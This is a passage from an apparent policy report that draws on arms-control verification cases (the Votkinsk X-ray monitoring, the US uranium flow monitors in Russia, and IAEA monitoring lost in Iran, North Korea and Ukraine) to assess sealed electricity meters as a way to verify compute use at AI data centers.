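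In the dispute, the fallback worked for one of the three railcars. The inspectors saw that the missile they had been holding had three stages, which fits an SS-25. For the other two railcars, the agency's history mentions only manual inspection, which would not have settled the question. The Americans could have asked to open those canisters too, but that would have used up more of the eight openings allowed that year.

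### The Special Verification Commission

The treaty's standing body for such problems, the Special Verification Commission, met whenever either government asked. It settled the details of inspection equipment and could change the inspection procedures without amending the treaty, so the two governments did not need new approval from their legislatures for technical matters such as the specification of an X-ray machine.

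The commission first met in Geneva in June 1988, and questions from Votkinsk and Magna took up much of its first 18 months. Problems went from the site to the two capitals and then to Geneva. The U.S. Department of State records that the two sides signed a statement on inspection procedures at Votkinsk at the commission's third session, in December 1988. The 1989 memorandum came out of the same work.

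In March 1990 this route was too slow, because a railcar was already standing in the yard. The foreign ministers took up the matter, and experts settled it beside the machine. The experts could work quickly partly because the rules from Geneva already defined CargoScan's purpose. Look also represented the Defense Secretary on the commission, so he presumably knew those rules well.

Podvig and Woolf conclude from several such cases that these bodies work best when both governments want to avoid a political dispute. The commission's later history supports this. The United States raised concerns with Moscow about a new Russian cruise missile in 2013, but the commission did not formally meet to discuss it until late 2016. Russia denied any violation and complained that it had seen no evidence, and the United States never released the evidence it had. The inspections had ended long before, so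 experts from both sides had no railcar or machine to examine together.

### From the INF Treaty to START

Russia continued to host the American inspectors after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 1994 and provided a second legal basis for monitoring Votkinsk. The INF inspections ended on schedule in May 2001. The Americans stayed at the gate under START until it expired in 2009, when the post closed after 21 years.

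Under START, the two governments once dealt with lookalike missiles very differently, by adding visible markings. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, which was essentially its existing Topol-M missile with several warheads instead of one. START prohibited adding warheads to an existing type, and a new type was supposed to have differences that inspectors could see, but the RS-24 had none. The two sides agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint and attach a red box to the missile's container.

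In the 1980s the United States built an X-ray machine to detect a 20-centimeter difference that Soviet designers had introduced. Two decades later it accepted a red box as the distinguishing feature. Podvig and Woolf attribute this to an apparent political decision in Washington not to press the matter. Even excellent instruments at a site can contribute little if the governments have decided what they want to find.

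Russian officials spoke warmly of the post at first. When the Americans opened their new housing in June 1989, V. G. Tolmachev, the director of the missile plant, said that at his gate "two governments [were] reconstructed here in miniature." By 2007, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, President Vladimir Putin was saying that the INF Treaty no longer served Russia's interests. The post depended on a permission with a time limit, and a host that changes its mind can let such a permission expire.

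*Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) describes a cargo X-ray system at the port of Tacoma, Washington, as CargoScan's direct descendant.

### Resident inspectors and unattended meters

Votkinsk is strong evidence that a host will tolerate foreigners and their instruments beside a very sensitive site for a long time. The plant made some of the Soviet Union's most important weapons, in a city closed to outsiders. Votkinsk is also good evidence that a host will accept an instrument that could reveal too much, if the host can help set the instrument's limits and check them for itself.

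Votkinsk provides much less evidence about whether an instrument can be trusted when unattended. Up to 30 people lived beside CargoScan and operated it, and they would probably have noticed a stranger opening a cabinet. With an unattended electricity meter, seals and signed data would have to reveal tampering instead. The flow monitors that the United States later placed in Russian uranium plants are a closer test of unattended monitoring.

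The equipment at Votkinsk also stood outside the fence. Inspectors could copy this at some data centers by metering the power lines where they enter the site, so the host would not have to let foreigners near its computers. But a missile plant has to send its product out through a gate, while a data center can generate electricity inside its fence, so inspectors at the boundary would need another way to account for generators and batteries.

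The two governments could argue for eight days because the inspectors were keeping the railcar and its canister in a heated building. When time ran out, the Soviet side could still open the canister and let the inspectors look inside. An inspector at a data center cannot hold a week of electricity use for later examination.

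## American flow monitors in Russian uranium plants

From 1999 to 2013, American instruments measured weapons uranium in Russian plants as the plants diluted it into reactor fuel for sale to the United States. The instruments ran unattended, unlike the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, which had a crew day and night. Americans visited two of the three plants only about six times a year. The instruments also measured a continuous flow, as an electricity meter does.

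### The uranium purchase agreement

In February 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons over 20 years and sell the product to the United States. Weapons uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while reactor fuel contains at most 5 percent. The 500 tonnes were enough for about 20,000 warheads, and Russia expected to earn about $12 billion.

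*Energy from Bombs*, by the State Department adviser Timbie (2004), describes the American aim as keeping weapons uranium out of the hands of hostile states and groups. Washington therefore cared where the fuel came from. Russia's enrichment plants could also make reactor fuel from natural uranium, and diluted weapons uranium met the same commercial standard. Without checks, Russia could have sold ordinary fuel under the agreement and kept the weapons uranium. It would also have got around a trade barrier, because in 1992 the United States had effectively shut out Russian uranium and then reopened its market mainly to fuel from weapons.

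In *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, two former Russian officials, Pavlov and Rybachenkov, write that Russia ruled out diluting the uranium in the United States because its exact isotopic composition was secret. The Americans therefore had to do their checking in Russian cities closed to outsiders.

Fuel deliveries began before the checks, and GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, found that 496 of the 1,487 tonnes delivered by the end of 1998 had left Russia without any monitoring. American officials told the auditors that this was deliberate, because they wanted the material out of Russia quickly. From 1996, inspectors at Novouralsk could ask for samples from the pipes up to four times a year. The 11 samples taken by October 1998 showed only that the plant was diluting weapons-grade uranium at the times they were taken. In October 1996 Russia agreed to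 continuous monitoring and other stronger measures in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries.

### How the monitors measured uranium

The Americans installed their equipment, the Blend Down Monitoring System, at Novouralsk in early 1999, at Zelenogorsk in February 2003 and at Seversk in October 2004. Only those three plants diluted the uranium, so from then on the system covered all of the dilution.

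In each plant, two pipes carrying uranium hexafluoride gas met at a junction, and a third pipe carried the mixture away. One incoming pipe carried weapons uranium, and the other carried uranium enriched to about 1.5 percent to dilute it. Each of the three pipes had an enrichment monitor from Los Alamos National Laboratory and a flow monitor from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

Benton, Decman and Leich (2005), in *Transparency*, explain that the enrichment monitor counted gamma rays that uranium-235 emits at one particular energy. A higher count could mean more enriched uranium or just more gas, so the instrument also sent gamma rays from a small radioactive source through the pipe to measure the gas's density.

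*Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation for Transparency in HEU Blenddown* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 1999) describes how the flow monitor marked the gas. Neutrons from a californium source beside the pipe split some of the passing uranium-235 atoms. A shutter repeatedly blocked and released the neutrons, so the fragments traveled down the pipe in pulses, and detectors farther along picked up their gamma rays.

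The time a pulse took to arrive gave the speed of the gas, and its strength gave the amount of uranium-235 in each meter of pipe. Multiplying the two gave the flow. For example, if the gas moved at 0.1 meters per second and each meter of pipe held 4.5 grams of uranium-235, then 0.45 grams passed every second. The software recalculated the flow every minute.

The same technique could show that weapons uranium had reached the product pipe. The shutter on the weapons-uranium pipe operated for ten minutes, then stayed closed for ten. If detectors on the product pipe registered the same 20-minute cycle, gas from the weapons-uranium pipe had passed through the junction.

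### The three-pipe balance

Uranium neither appears nor disappears at the junction, so the amount going in must equal the amount coming out. This is true of total uranium and, separately, of uranium-235:

*H* + *B* = *P*

*hH* + *bB* = *pP*

Here *H*, *B* and *P* are the total uranium flows in the weapons-uranium, diluting and product pipes, and *h*, *b* and *p* are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The flow monitors measured the uranium-235 flows (*hH*, *bB* and *pP*), and dividing each by the corresponding fraction gave the total uranium flow in that pipe.

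The table shows an example, with flows in the range for which Oak Ridge designed the Seversk monitors.

| Pipe | Enrichment | Uranium-235 (grams per second) | Total uranium (grams per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons uranium in | 90% | 0.450 | 0.5 |
| Diluting uranium in | 1.5% | 0.258 | 17.2 |
| Product out | 4% | 0.708 | 17.7 |

Both columns add up. At this rate, a plant would each day dilute about 43 kilograms of weapons uranium and fill roughly one shipping cylinder, which holds about 1.5 tonnes of fuel.

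Inspectors can check the readings against one another. Given the three enrichments, the diluting flow must be (0.90 − 0.04) / (0.04 − 0.015), or 34.4, times the weapons-uranium flow. If half the weapons uranium left the system between its monitor and the junction, the product would carry 0.483 grams of uranium-235 per second instead of 0.708, and its enrichment would fall to about 2.8 percent. To hide the loss, someone would have to falsify readings on more than one instrument by matching amounts.

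The enrichment readings were particularly valuable because the specification for the flow monitors allowed large errors. *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor and Its Implementation* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 2005) gives an uncertainty of 25 percent for each uranium-235 flow at Seversk. If the errors in the three flows were independent, the combined uncertainty in the example would be about 0.22 grams per second, nearly half the flow of uranium-235 from weapons.

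The monitors did much better than this in practice. At Seversk they differed from the plant's measurements by 1.5 percent on the weapons-uranium pipe, 8.8 percent on the diluting pipe and 0.2 percent on the product pipe. If the monitors' errors were that small, the combined uncertainty would fall to about 0.02 grams per second, or 5 percent of the weapons uranium-235. But agreement with the plant's measurements doesn't prove that either set was right.

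The balance also misses any error that all three flow monitors share. If each read 10 percent low, the inputs would still add up to the output. The Americans could check for such an error because the product went to the United States, where they could weigh and analyze it. After GAO raised the matter in 1999, the American buyer began sending the Department of Energy monthly reports on what the cylinders contained.

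### Getting Russian approval

The two governments agreed on the first installation, at Novouralsk, in December 1996. *Certification of U.S. Instrumentation in Russian Nuclear Processing Facilities* (Mastal, Powell and colleagues, 2000), a paper by American and Russian authors, reports that the equipment had to meet all Russian regulations and that the United States had to pay to certify it.

The two sides had wanted equipment that fitted around the existing pipes, so that nobody would have to cut into them. This meant using radioactive sources, which brought in Russia's nuclear regulators (Mastal, Benton and Glaser, *Implementation of U.S. Transparency Monitoring under the U.S./Russian HEU Purchase Agreement*, 1999). The equipment was therefore harder to license.

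A Russian testing institute wrote the safety and operating requirements, which the atomic energy ministry and the plant approved in May 1998. The institute then assessed the equipment against them, another institute reviewed the work, and the nuclear regulator gave final approval. Meanwhile, the Americans ran the system at a uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, and showed it to a Russian delegation. Because the American regulator approved that trial, the Americans did not have to do further acceptance tests in Russia. Installation began on January 11, 1999, and a joint committee accepted the system on February 2.

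GAO put the delay at two years and attributed it partly to licensing and partly to Russian concerns about how the United States would use the data. Even with the equipment in place, the governments had not agreed on how the Americans would remove the data, or what would happen if it differed from the plant's records.

The two countries also disagreed about what Russia had promised. The United States believed it had won the right to install the equipment at every plant that diluted uranium, but in September 1998 a Russian official called Novouralsk a pilot test and said there were no specific plans for the others. The Department of Energy hoped to equip Zelenogorsk by September 1999. It did not ship the equipment until December 2001, and Russia accepted it 14 months later (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 2005, *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation*). The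 same steps took only eight months at Seversk. The last installation came eight years after the 1996 agreement.

### Seals, data and repairs

Russian authorities had 30 days to inspect the equipment for Zelenogorsk and Seversk before installation. Uckan and colleagues' reports on the two plants describe the calibration that followed, but no American check for tampering. They also don't mention tamper-indicating enclosures or data authentication. The system may have had such protections, since public reports can leave out security details. If it did not, the Americans relied mainly on their visits and on the cross-checks between pipes.

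American inspectors put seals on uranium containers and some plant equipment, and left portable detectors under seal at each plant. Russian technicians operated the detectors while the Americans watched, because the Americans were not certified to work there.

The inspectors collected the monitors' data on site. At Novouralsk, the United States had a permanent office whose staff could visit the plant every day. The other plants allowed up to six visits a year, each lasting up to five days, and the Americans had to give 30 working days' notice. A fault there could go unnoticed for around two months unless the plant reported it. For 2005, when all three systems were already in place, the Americans planned 24 visits to the program's four plants, although Pavlov and Rybachenkov write that the monitors eliminated the need for regular visits.

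The inspectors also compared the readings with the plants' accounting records. The Russian ministry first reviewed these records for classified information, and it could take two months for the Americans to receive them. If a record contained commercial secrets, inspectors could only copy the relevant figures by hand at the plant.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) explains that because access was limited, the designers chose simple, reliable, modular equipment that staff could repair quickly. The monitors' californium sources lose half their strength in about 2.65 years, so someone had to replace them about every two years. Russia could have degraded the flow measurements without touching the monitors, by refusing to let in new sources. An electricity meter has no radioactive source to replace, though it would still need occasional calibration.

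The first system had a fault that testing in the United States had not revealed. Novouralsk had a main and a reserve line, each with its own set of monitors. *Commissioning Measurements and Experience*, an Oak Ridge paper, reports that each set worked alone but both failed when run together. Electromagnetic interference in the plant disturbed the cable that synchronized them. Engineers reproduced the fault at Oak Ridge and fixed it on a visit in June 1999. High-voltage equipment at a data center could cause similar trouble, so inspectors would be wise to test a meter beside live switchgear before relying on it.

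Oak Ridge counts the Novouralsk system as operational from February 1999, but GAO reported in September 1999 that the system was not yet in routine use. At Seversk, the flow monitors had needed no repairs or maintenance by July 2005. That is a good start, but the record covers only about nine months.

### What the auditors said the system could not show

The monitors could measure how enriched the uranium was, but they could not show whether it had come from a weapon, because Russia had also made highly enriched uranium for naval and research reactors. GAO reported that the Americans had no access to the plants that dismantled warheads. They first saw the material when it arrived elsewhere in sealed containers, and their access was too limited to follow it through the whole process.

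The Americans asked to watch workers cut the weapon parts into metal chips and suggested covering the parts because their shapes were secret. One Russian plant showed interest in demonstrating this, but the ministry had not approved it by mid-1999.

American officials told GAO they were confident that Russia was diluting weapons-grade uranium. But they said they would not be highly confident about all the fuel they bought until continuous monitors were running at all three plants. In 1997 they rejected one cylinder of fuel because it did not meet the agreement's requirements. The American buyer later paid for it under a separate commercial contract.

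The lack of proof of the uranium's origin mattered less for preventing theft than for reducing arsenals. A tonne of 90 percent uranium is equally dangerous in a thief's hands whether it came from warheads or a reserve stock, and diluting it removes the danger either way. But the monitors could not show that Russia had dismantled any warheads. *HEU Transparency Program*, a paper on the American office at Novouralsk, explains that the agreement deliberately avoided the rigid verification procedures of earlier treaties.

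### Why Russia cooperated

Russia was interested in the money from the start. Thomas Neff, the American researcher who proposed the deal, told the nuclear fuel consultancy UxC that when he described the idea to the head of Russia's weapons program in 1991, the official immediately asked how much he could sell.

Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that Russia's total revenue could have reached $17 billion. In 1999, after a financial crisis, the sales provided almost 3 percent of the federal government's income. When Russian legislators discussed withdrawing from the agreement that year, Rybachenkov, then at the Foreign Ministry, told them the nuclear industry badly needed the money. The legislature rejected withdrawal.

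The monitors measured the same uranium that Russia was selling. Benton and colleagues note that the commercial contract depended on assurance that the agreement's monitoring objectives were being met, so a plant that disabled the monitors would have put its sales at risk.

Payment also caused the worst dispute. Because of American trade restrictions, Russia at first received prompt payment for only about two-thirds of the fuel's value. Partly for this reason, its export company suspended deliveries from August 1998 to March 1999. The dispute did not stop the technical work at Novouralsk, where the Americans installed the first monitors during the suspension.

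The $100 million advance might have got the continuous monitors running sooner if the United States had held back part of it until they worked. Russia received the money in December 1996, more than two years before the first continuous monitor was in place. In February 1998 the Department of Energy reported that Russia had carried out 95 percent of the measures linked to the payment, although none of the continuous monitors was running.

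### A host that is not being paid

Votkinsk shows that a host may accept inspectors without payment if it gets similar rights in return. But even with billions of dollars at stake, the Americans needed eight years to equip three plants with flow monitors. A metering program without comparable benefits for the host could easily take longer.

The payments also made Russia want the monitors to register more weapons uranium. To cheat, it would have had to make them register uranium that was not there, and then deliver enough fuel to match. A host that had agreed to limit its computing would instead want its meters to register less electricity than the data center used, so the Russian plants provide little evidence about how well instruments work against a host that wants to hide part of a flow. Inspectors also could not count a data center's output in their own country, as the Americans could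 with the fuel.

An AI agreement might offer a different reward, such as permission to import advanced chips for as long as the meters keep providing valid data. The reward would have to be something the host could not easily get elsewhere. Russia lost much of its commercial reason to continue the uranium agreement after 2008, when the United States agreed to let it sell ordinary reactor fuel directly to American power companies starting in 2014. Russian officials refused to extend the agreement, saying their own nuclear industry would need the remaining surplus weapons uranium. World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* (2013) reported that the last shipment arrived that December.

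## When the host removes instruments or withholds their data

Russia let the American flow monitors run until the uranium agreement ended, but Iran and North Korea cut monitoring short while the IAEA still needed it. The agency learned of these interruptions almost at once, usually because the host announced them. Finding out what the host did without monitoring was much harder, and getting an effective response from other governments was harder still. Inspectors could face the same problems if an electricity meter at an AI data center stopped sending data.

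### What Iran accepted in 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The deal let the IAEA install instruments that Iran's safeguards agreement did not require. The agency used cameras to monitor the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so if inspectors knew how many rotor tubes the workshops had made, they could work out the maximum number of centrifuges Iran could have built with them. A flow meter measured the output of a heavy-water plant at Khondab, and an online enrichment monitor measured the uranium gas in the pipes of the main enrichment plant at Natanz.

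American laboratories had first developed the enrichment monitor for the Russian uranium purchase, according to NNSA's *OLEM* (2016), an article by the U.S. National Nuclear Security Administration. Like the monitors in the Russian plants, it counts gamma rays from uranium-235 and corrects for the amount of gas in the pipe. The older monitors measured the density of the gas with a radioactive source, but the newer instrument works it out from pressure and temperature. In simplified form, the calculation is:

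*E* = *k* × *C* × *T* / *p*

Here *E* is the enrichment, *C* is the rate of gamma rays from the gas, *T* is the gas's absolute temperature, *p* is its pressure, and *k* is a constant found by calibration. Suppose uranium enriched to 3.5 percent gives 700 counts a minute. If the count rises to 1,400 while the temperature and pressure stay the same, the enrichment has doubled to 7 percent. If the pressure has doubled too, the enrichment is unchanged, and the count rose because the pipe holds more gas.

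A small computer in the instrument makes this calculation continuously and sends the results over an encrypted network to a computer that inspectors can consult. Inspectors previously took samples and could wait up to three weeks for the results. The instrument has no radioactive source to replace, and *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* says it was meant to sit outside the centrifuge halls, where technicians can reach it more easily.

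The monitor still relied on the host for one input, the pressure signal. *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants*, a summary from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, notes that the design assumed this signal would be shared with the operator, and that the IAEA wanted an independent way to measure the density. A pressure reading 10 percent too high would make the enrichment look about 9 percent too low.

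The monitor also covered only the pipes it was attached to. In April 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent at a separate pilot plant at Natanz. Inspectors learned the enrichment level there from Iran and from their own samples, which showed up to 63 percent, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022).

### Recordings that Iran kept

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. A year later Iran began to abandon its own commitments step by step, and in December 2020 its parliament passed a law to end the extra inspections unless Iran got relief from sanctions. The IAEA and Iran's atomic energy organization then reached a compromise, which took effect in February 2021. The instruments would keep recording, and inspectors could service them every three months, but the data would stay in Iran under seal. The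 IAEA would get access to it if Iran returned to the deal.

Withholding the recordings gave Iran something to bargain with. Its officials said at first that they would erase them if the United States did not lift its sanctions within three months, but they later extended the arrangement. The IAEA might still be able to reconstruct events eventually, but in the meantime it could not use the recordings to tell whether Iran was building more centrifuges than it declared.

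It also left the evidence exposed to attack. In June 2021 an attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, hit a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, near Tehran. It damaged some of the IAEA's equipment, and the agency lost data. Iran acknowledged removing several damaged cameras. Karimi and Debre report in *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras* that the head of Iran's nuclear program tried to present the removal as a response to other countries' failure to keep their side of the 2015 deal.

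Iran did not let the IAEA install replacement cameras at Karaj until December 2021. Iranian officials suspected that saboteurs had used the earlier cameras, a claim the IAEA firmly rejected. As part of the agreement on replacements, the agency gave Iranian security officials a sample camera to examine with inspectors present. A host may therefore have to keep certifying instruments after they are installed, because an attack can revive suspicions that the first examination had settled.

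The IAEA couldn't be certain that the workshop had made nothing while the cameras were missing. According to the IAEA's June 2022 report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, which has the same title as the September report, inspectors could no longer gain full knowledge of rotor production since February 2021. But if Iran returned to the deal, they could still check whether its declarations were consistent with the surviving recordings.

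Storing an encrypted copy of the recordings abroad, with Iran holding the key, would have protected them from the attack, but Iran could still have refused to hand over the key.

### The removal of June 2022

On June 8, 2022, Iran asked the IAEA to remove the instruments added under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency's Board was meeting that day to criticize Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran wrote that the instruments went beyond its safeguards agreement.

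Over the next three days, inspectors took down 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor and the flow meter at Khondab, and stored them at the sites under IAEA seals. About 40 other cameras stayed in operation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022). The first instruments removed were those Iran regarded as voluntary. Tamper protection made no difference because nobody had to break a seal or alter a reading.

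The IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks and the earlier recordings stayed sealed. VOA reported that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, warned that losing continuity of knowledge would be a "fatal blow" to talks on reviving the deal. The deadline passed, and in May 2023 Iran let the agency put some cameras back in workshops at Isfahan but did not give inspectors the recordings.

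### Why later access could not restore the record

By September 2022 the instruments had been out of use for more than 12 weeks. To rebuild its knowledge, the IAEA would have needed to obtain all of Iran's records for the gap, carry out additional inspections, and establish that the recordings made before the removal were complete and accurate. Even if all this succeeded, the agency expected considerable difficulty in confirming Iran's stock of centrifuges and heavy water. By May 2025 it had concluded that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and how much heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, Iran had made and now held (IAEA (2025)).

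For example, suppose inspectors knew of 10,000 centrifuges before a gap. The host declares that it made 3,000 during the gap and that 1,000 broke. Inspectors visit and find 12,000 working machines and 1,000 broken ones, which matches the declaration. They would find the same numbers if the host had made 3,500 and moved 500 to a secret site. Those 500 would be enough for three groups of 166, the size Iran used for its newer centrifuges at Fordow. Inspectors could detect the difference only with a production record independent of the host.

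Enriched uranium was easier to track, because inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly and could measure the product. Losing the enrichment monitor therefore probably did less damage than losing the workshop cameras. Tracking electricity use is more like tracking centrifuge production, because it depends on a record made at the time.

### After the attacks of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the agency stopped inspecting when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

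In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reported that inspectors returned to some of the 13 facilities unaffected by the attacks but to none of the seven damaged ones that had held nuclear material. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the IAEA found that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement. Iran formally ended it in November, after the Board passed another resolution.

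The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and inspections stopped again. Grossi said an American-Iranian deal reached that June required access for inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*). Between the February attacks and November 2026, inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September.

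The table sets out what the IAEA has lost.

| Subject | Last reliable basis | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges, rotors and bellows | Monitoring up to February 2021 | The IAEA cannot restore the production record or state the current number |
| Heavy water and uranium ore concentrate | Monitoring up to February 2021 | The IAEA cannot restore the record |
| Enriched uranium | An estimate of 9,874.9 kilograms on June 13, 2025 | The IAEA cannot state the amount, enrichment or location |
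| The Isfahan enrichment plant | Iran's declaration of June 12, 2025 | The IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material |

The IAEA had planned to inspect the Isfahan enrichment plant for the first time on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. In November 2026, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know where the plant was. Inspectors had only a declaration, which gave them very little to work with.

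The most dangerous part of Iran's uranium stock was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. By the IAEA's standard, the full 440.9 kilograms would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. A 10 percent error in estimating how much the bombs had destroyed could therefore leave enough for one weapon unaccounted for.

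The IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored such uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. Inspectors who get in may be able to weigh what they find, but they will struggle to tell whether missing uranium is under rubble or has been moved elsewhere.

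### Iran's reasons

Iran's reasons have changed. In 2021 and 2022 it was mainly responding to what it saw as broken promises. It had accepted additional monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief, and the sanctions had returned. Iran therefore withheld the recordings, and the IAEA lost the evidence even though it had not restored the sanctions.

Since the attacks, Iran has stressed security. In September 2026 its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board that Iran had not suspended its obligations but was unable to perform them. He cited treaty-law rules on impossibility and fundamental change of circumstances (Najafi, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). He also pointed out that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. In November he argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects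 unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

This argument has some force. Inspectors could not work safely during the bombing, and they can't reasonably expect easy access to a collapsed tunnel. But Iran has also kept them out of facilities that the 2025 attacks did not damage, while hosting them at Bushehr, which it says was attacked in March and April 2026. Najafi blamed the war for the loss of continuity of knowledge, which is largely fair for the uranium, but the IAEA had lost track of the centrifuges well before the bombing began.

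Iran is also worried about leaks. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a letter in which Iran complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and asked the IAEA to keep its work confidential. The concern is understandable, because the Associated Press and Reuters both saw the agency's confidential November report on the day it went to member states. Any of those states could have leaked it, so the leak does not show that the IAEA's staff were careless.

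A state that hosts AI data centers might have similar fears in a crisis, because continuous power readings could help an attacker choose the most important buildings. The inspectorate would have to protect the readings from its own member governments as well as from outsiders.

### North Korea in December 2002

North Korea froze its plutonium program at Yongbyon in 1994 under an agreement with the United States, and the IAEA kept inspectors there to monitor the freeze. The agreement began to collapse in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment and the United States and its partners stopped promised deliveries of fuel oil. On December 12, North Korea announced it would restart its reactor and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras.

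Ten days later, the IAEA announced that North Korea had begun cutting seals and disabling cameras itself. Within days, North Korea had done the same at the pond that held about 8,000 used fuel rods and at the plant that could extract their plutonium. Inspectors were still on site to see this, but they left on December 31 on North Korea's orders.

Detection was almost immediate, but it did not stop North Korea from using the fuel. On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Later that year it said it had finished extracting plutonium from all the rods, which the IAEA could not check. The agency's Board had referred the case to the UN Security Council in February, less than two months after the first seals came off. The Council discussed it in April but took no action. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the Council then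 imposed sanctions.

### Data lost from Ukraine in 2022

In March 2022 the IAEA lost remote data from its instruments at the Ukrainian nuclear sites of Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia. Russian troops had occupied both, and fighting had disrupted power and communications. Ukraine, whose safeguards agreement covered the sites, had not chosen to withhold the data and wanted the IAEA's help.

At headquarters, data lost in this way can look much like data a host has withheld. When four Russian radioactivity monitoring stations stopped transmitting in 2019, outsiders could not prove why. The cause was easier to judge in Ukraine, because the war was visible and the Ukrainian authorities kept talking to the agency.

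Russian troops left Chernobyl at the end of March. IAEA technicians went there in April to work on the monitoring systems, and the site was sending data again by early June. The data connection from the Zaporizhzhia plant failed again for about two weeks from May 30 and for nearly a week from June 25. The IAEA kept staff at that plant from September.

These losses did much less harm than those in Iran. Instruments can keep recording after a link breaks, and most of the material at the two sites was used fuel in large, heavy assemblies that inspectors could count. The agency reported finding no sign of diversion. An electricity meter with its own battery and several months of data storage could survive a similar interruption if inspectors could eventually reach it and nobody had bypassed it in the meantime.

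### Getting a response

Even when inspectors are certain that a host is blocking them, they depend on governments to act. On June 12, 2025, the day before the Israeli attacks, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because of unexplained uranium traces at undeclared sites. The agency's statute requires the Board to report such a finding to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, describes how the Board repeatedly delayed this report to give Iran time to change course.

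The Board finally voted to report Iran on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Both can veto Security Council resolutions, so Murphy thought the Council was unlikely to take concrete action. In October, Grossi asked Iran at a Council meeting for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On November 19, the four Western governments were still pressing for the inspectors' return (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

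The Board had reason to be patient, because a host that still hopes for a settlement may want to restore access. In the 1990 dispute over the CargoScan X-ray machine, the two governments negotiated and had it working within a month, but both wanted the treaty to succeed at the time.

With electricity meters, delay would favor a host that wanted to cheat. A month without readings at a 100-megawatt data center could leave up to 72,000 megawatt-hours unaccounted for. The host could finish training a prohibited model in that time, and restoring the meter afterwards would not undo the training. An agreement could set a deadline for restoring the data and specify what other governments would do if the host missed it, though those governments would still have to follow through.

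## What sealed electricity meters at an AI data center would measure

In Iran, inspectors could convert a count of rotor tubes directly into a maximum number of centrifuges. Electricity use is a much less precise measure of computing. A good meter could measure the energy entering an AI data center to within a fraction of a percent, but a host can do very different amounts of computing with the same energy.

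### From the cable to a signed reading

If a data center takes 150 megawatts from the grid at 132 kilovolts, each of the three conductors carries about 660 amperes, far too much to feed directly into electronics. The measuring chain would produce a signed record of the electricity in five steps.

1. Instrument transformers scale the supply down. One might turn 1,000 amperes into 1 ampere, and another 132,000 volts into 110.

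2. The meter samples the small current *i* and voltage *v* thousands of times a second. For each conductor, it calculates *P* = *k*<sub>I</sub> × *k*<sub>V</sub> × average(*i* × *v*), where *k*<sub>I</sub> and *k*<sub>V</sub> are the transformer ratios (here 1,000 and 1,200). Adding the three conductors gives the site's power, and adding up the power over time gives its energy use.

3. A clock gives each reading a time.

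4. A signing unit numbers each reading and signs it with a private key, so that inspectors can detect altered or missing readings.

5. Storage holds the signed readings until inspectors collect them. One 100-byte reading a second comes to about 3 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory card.

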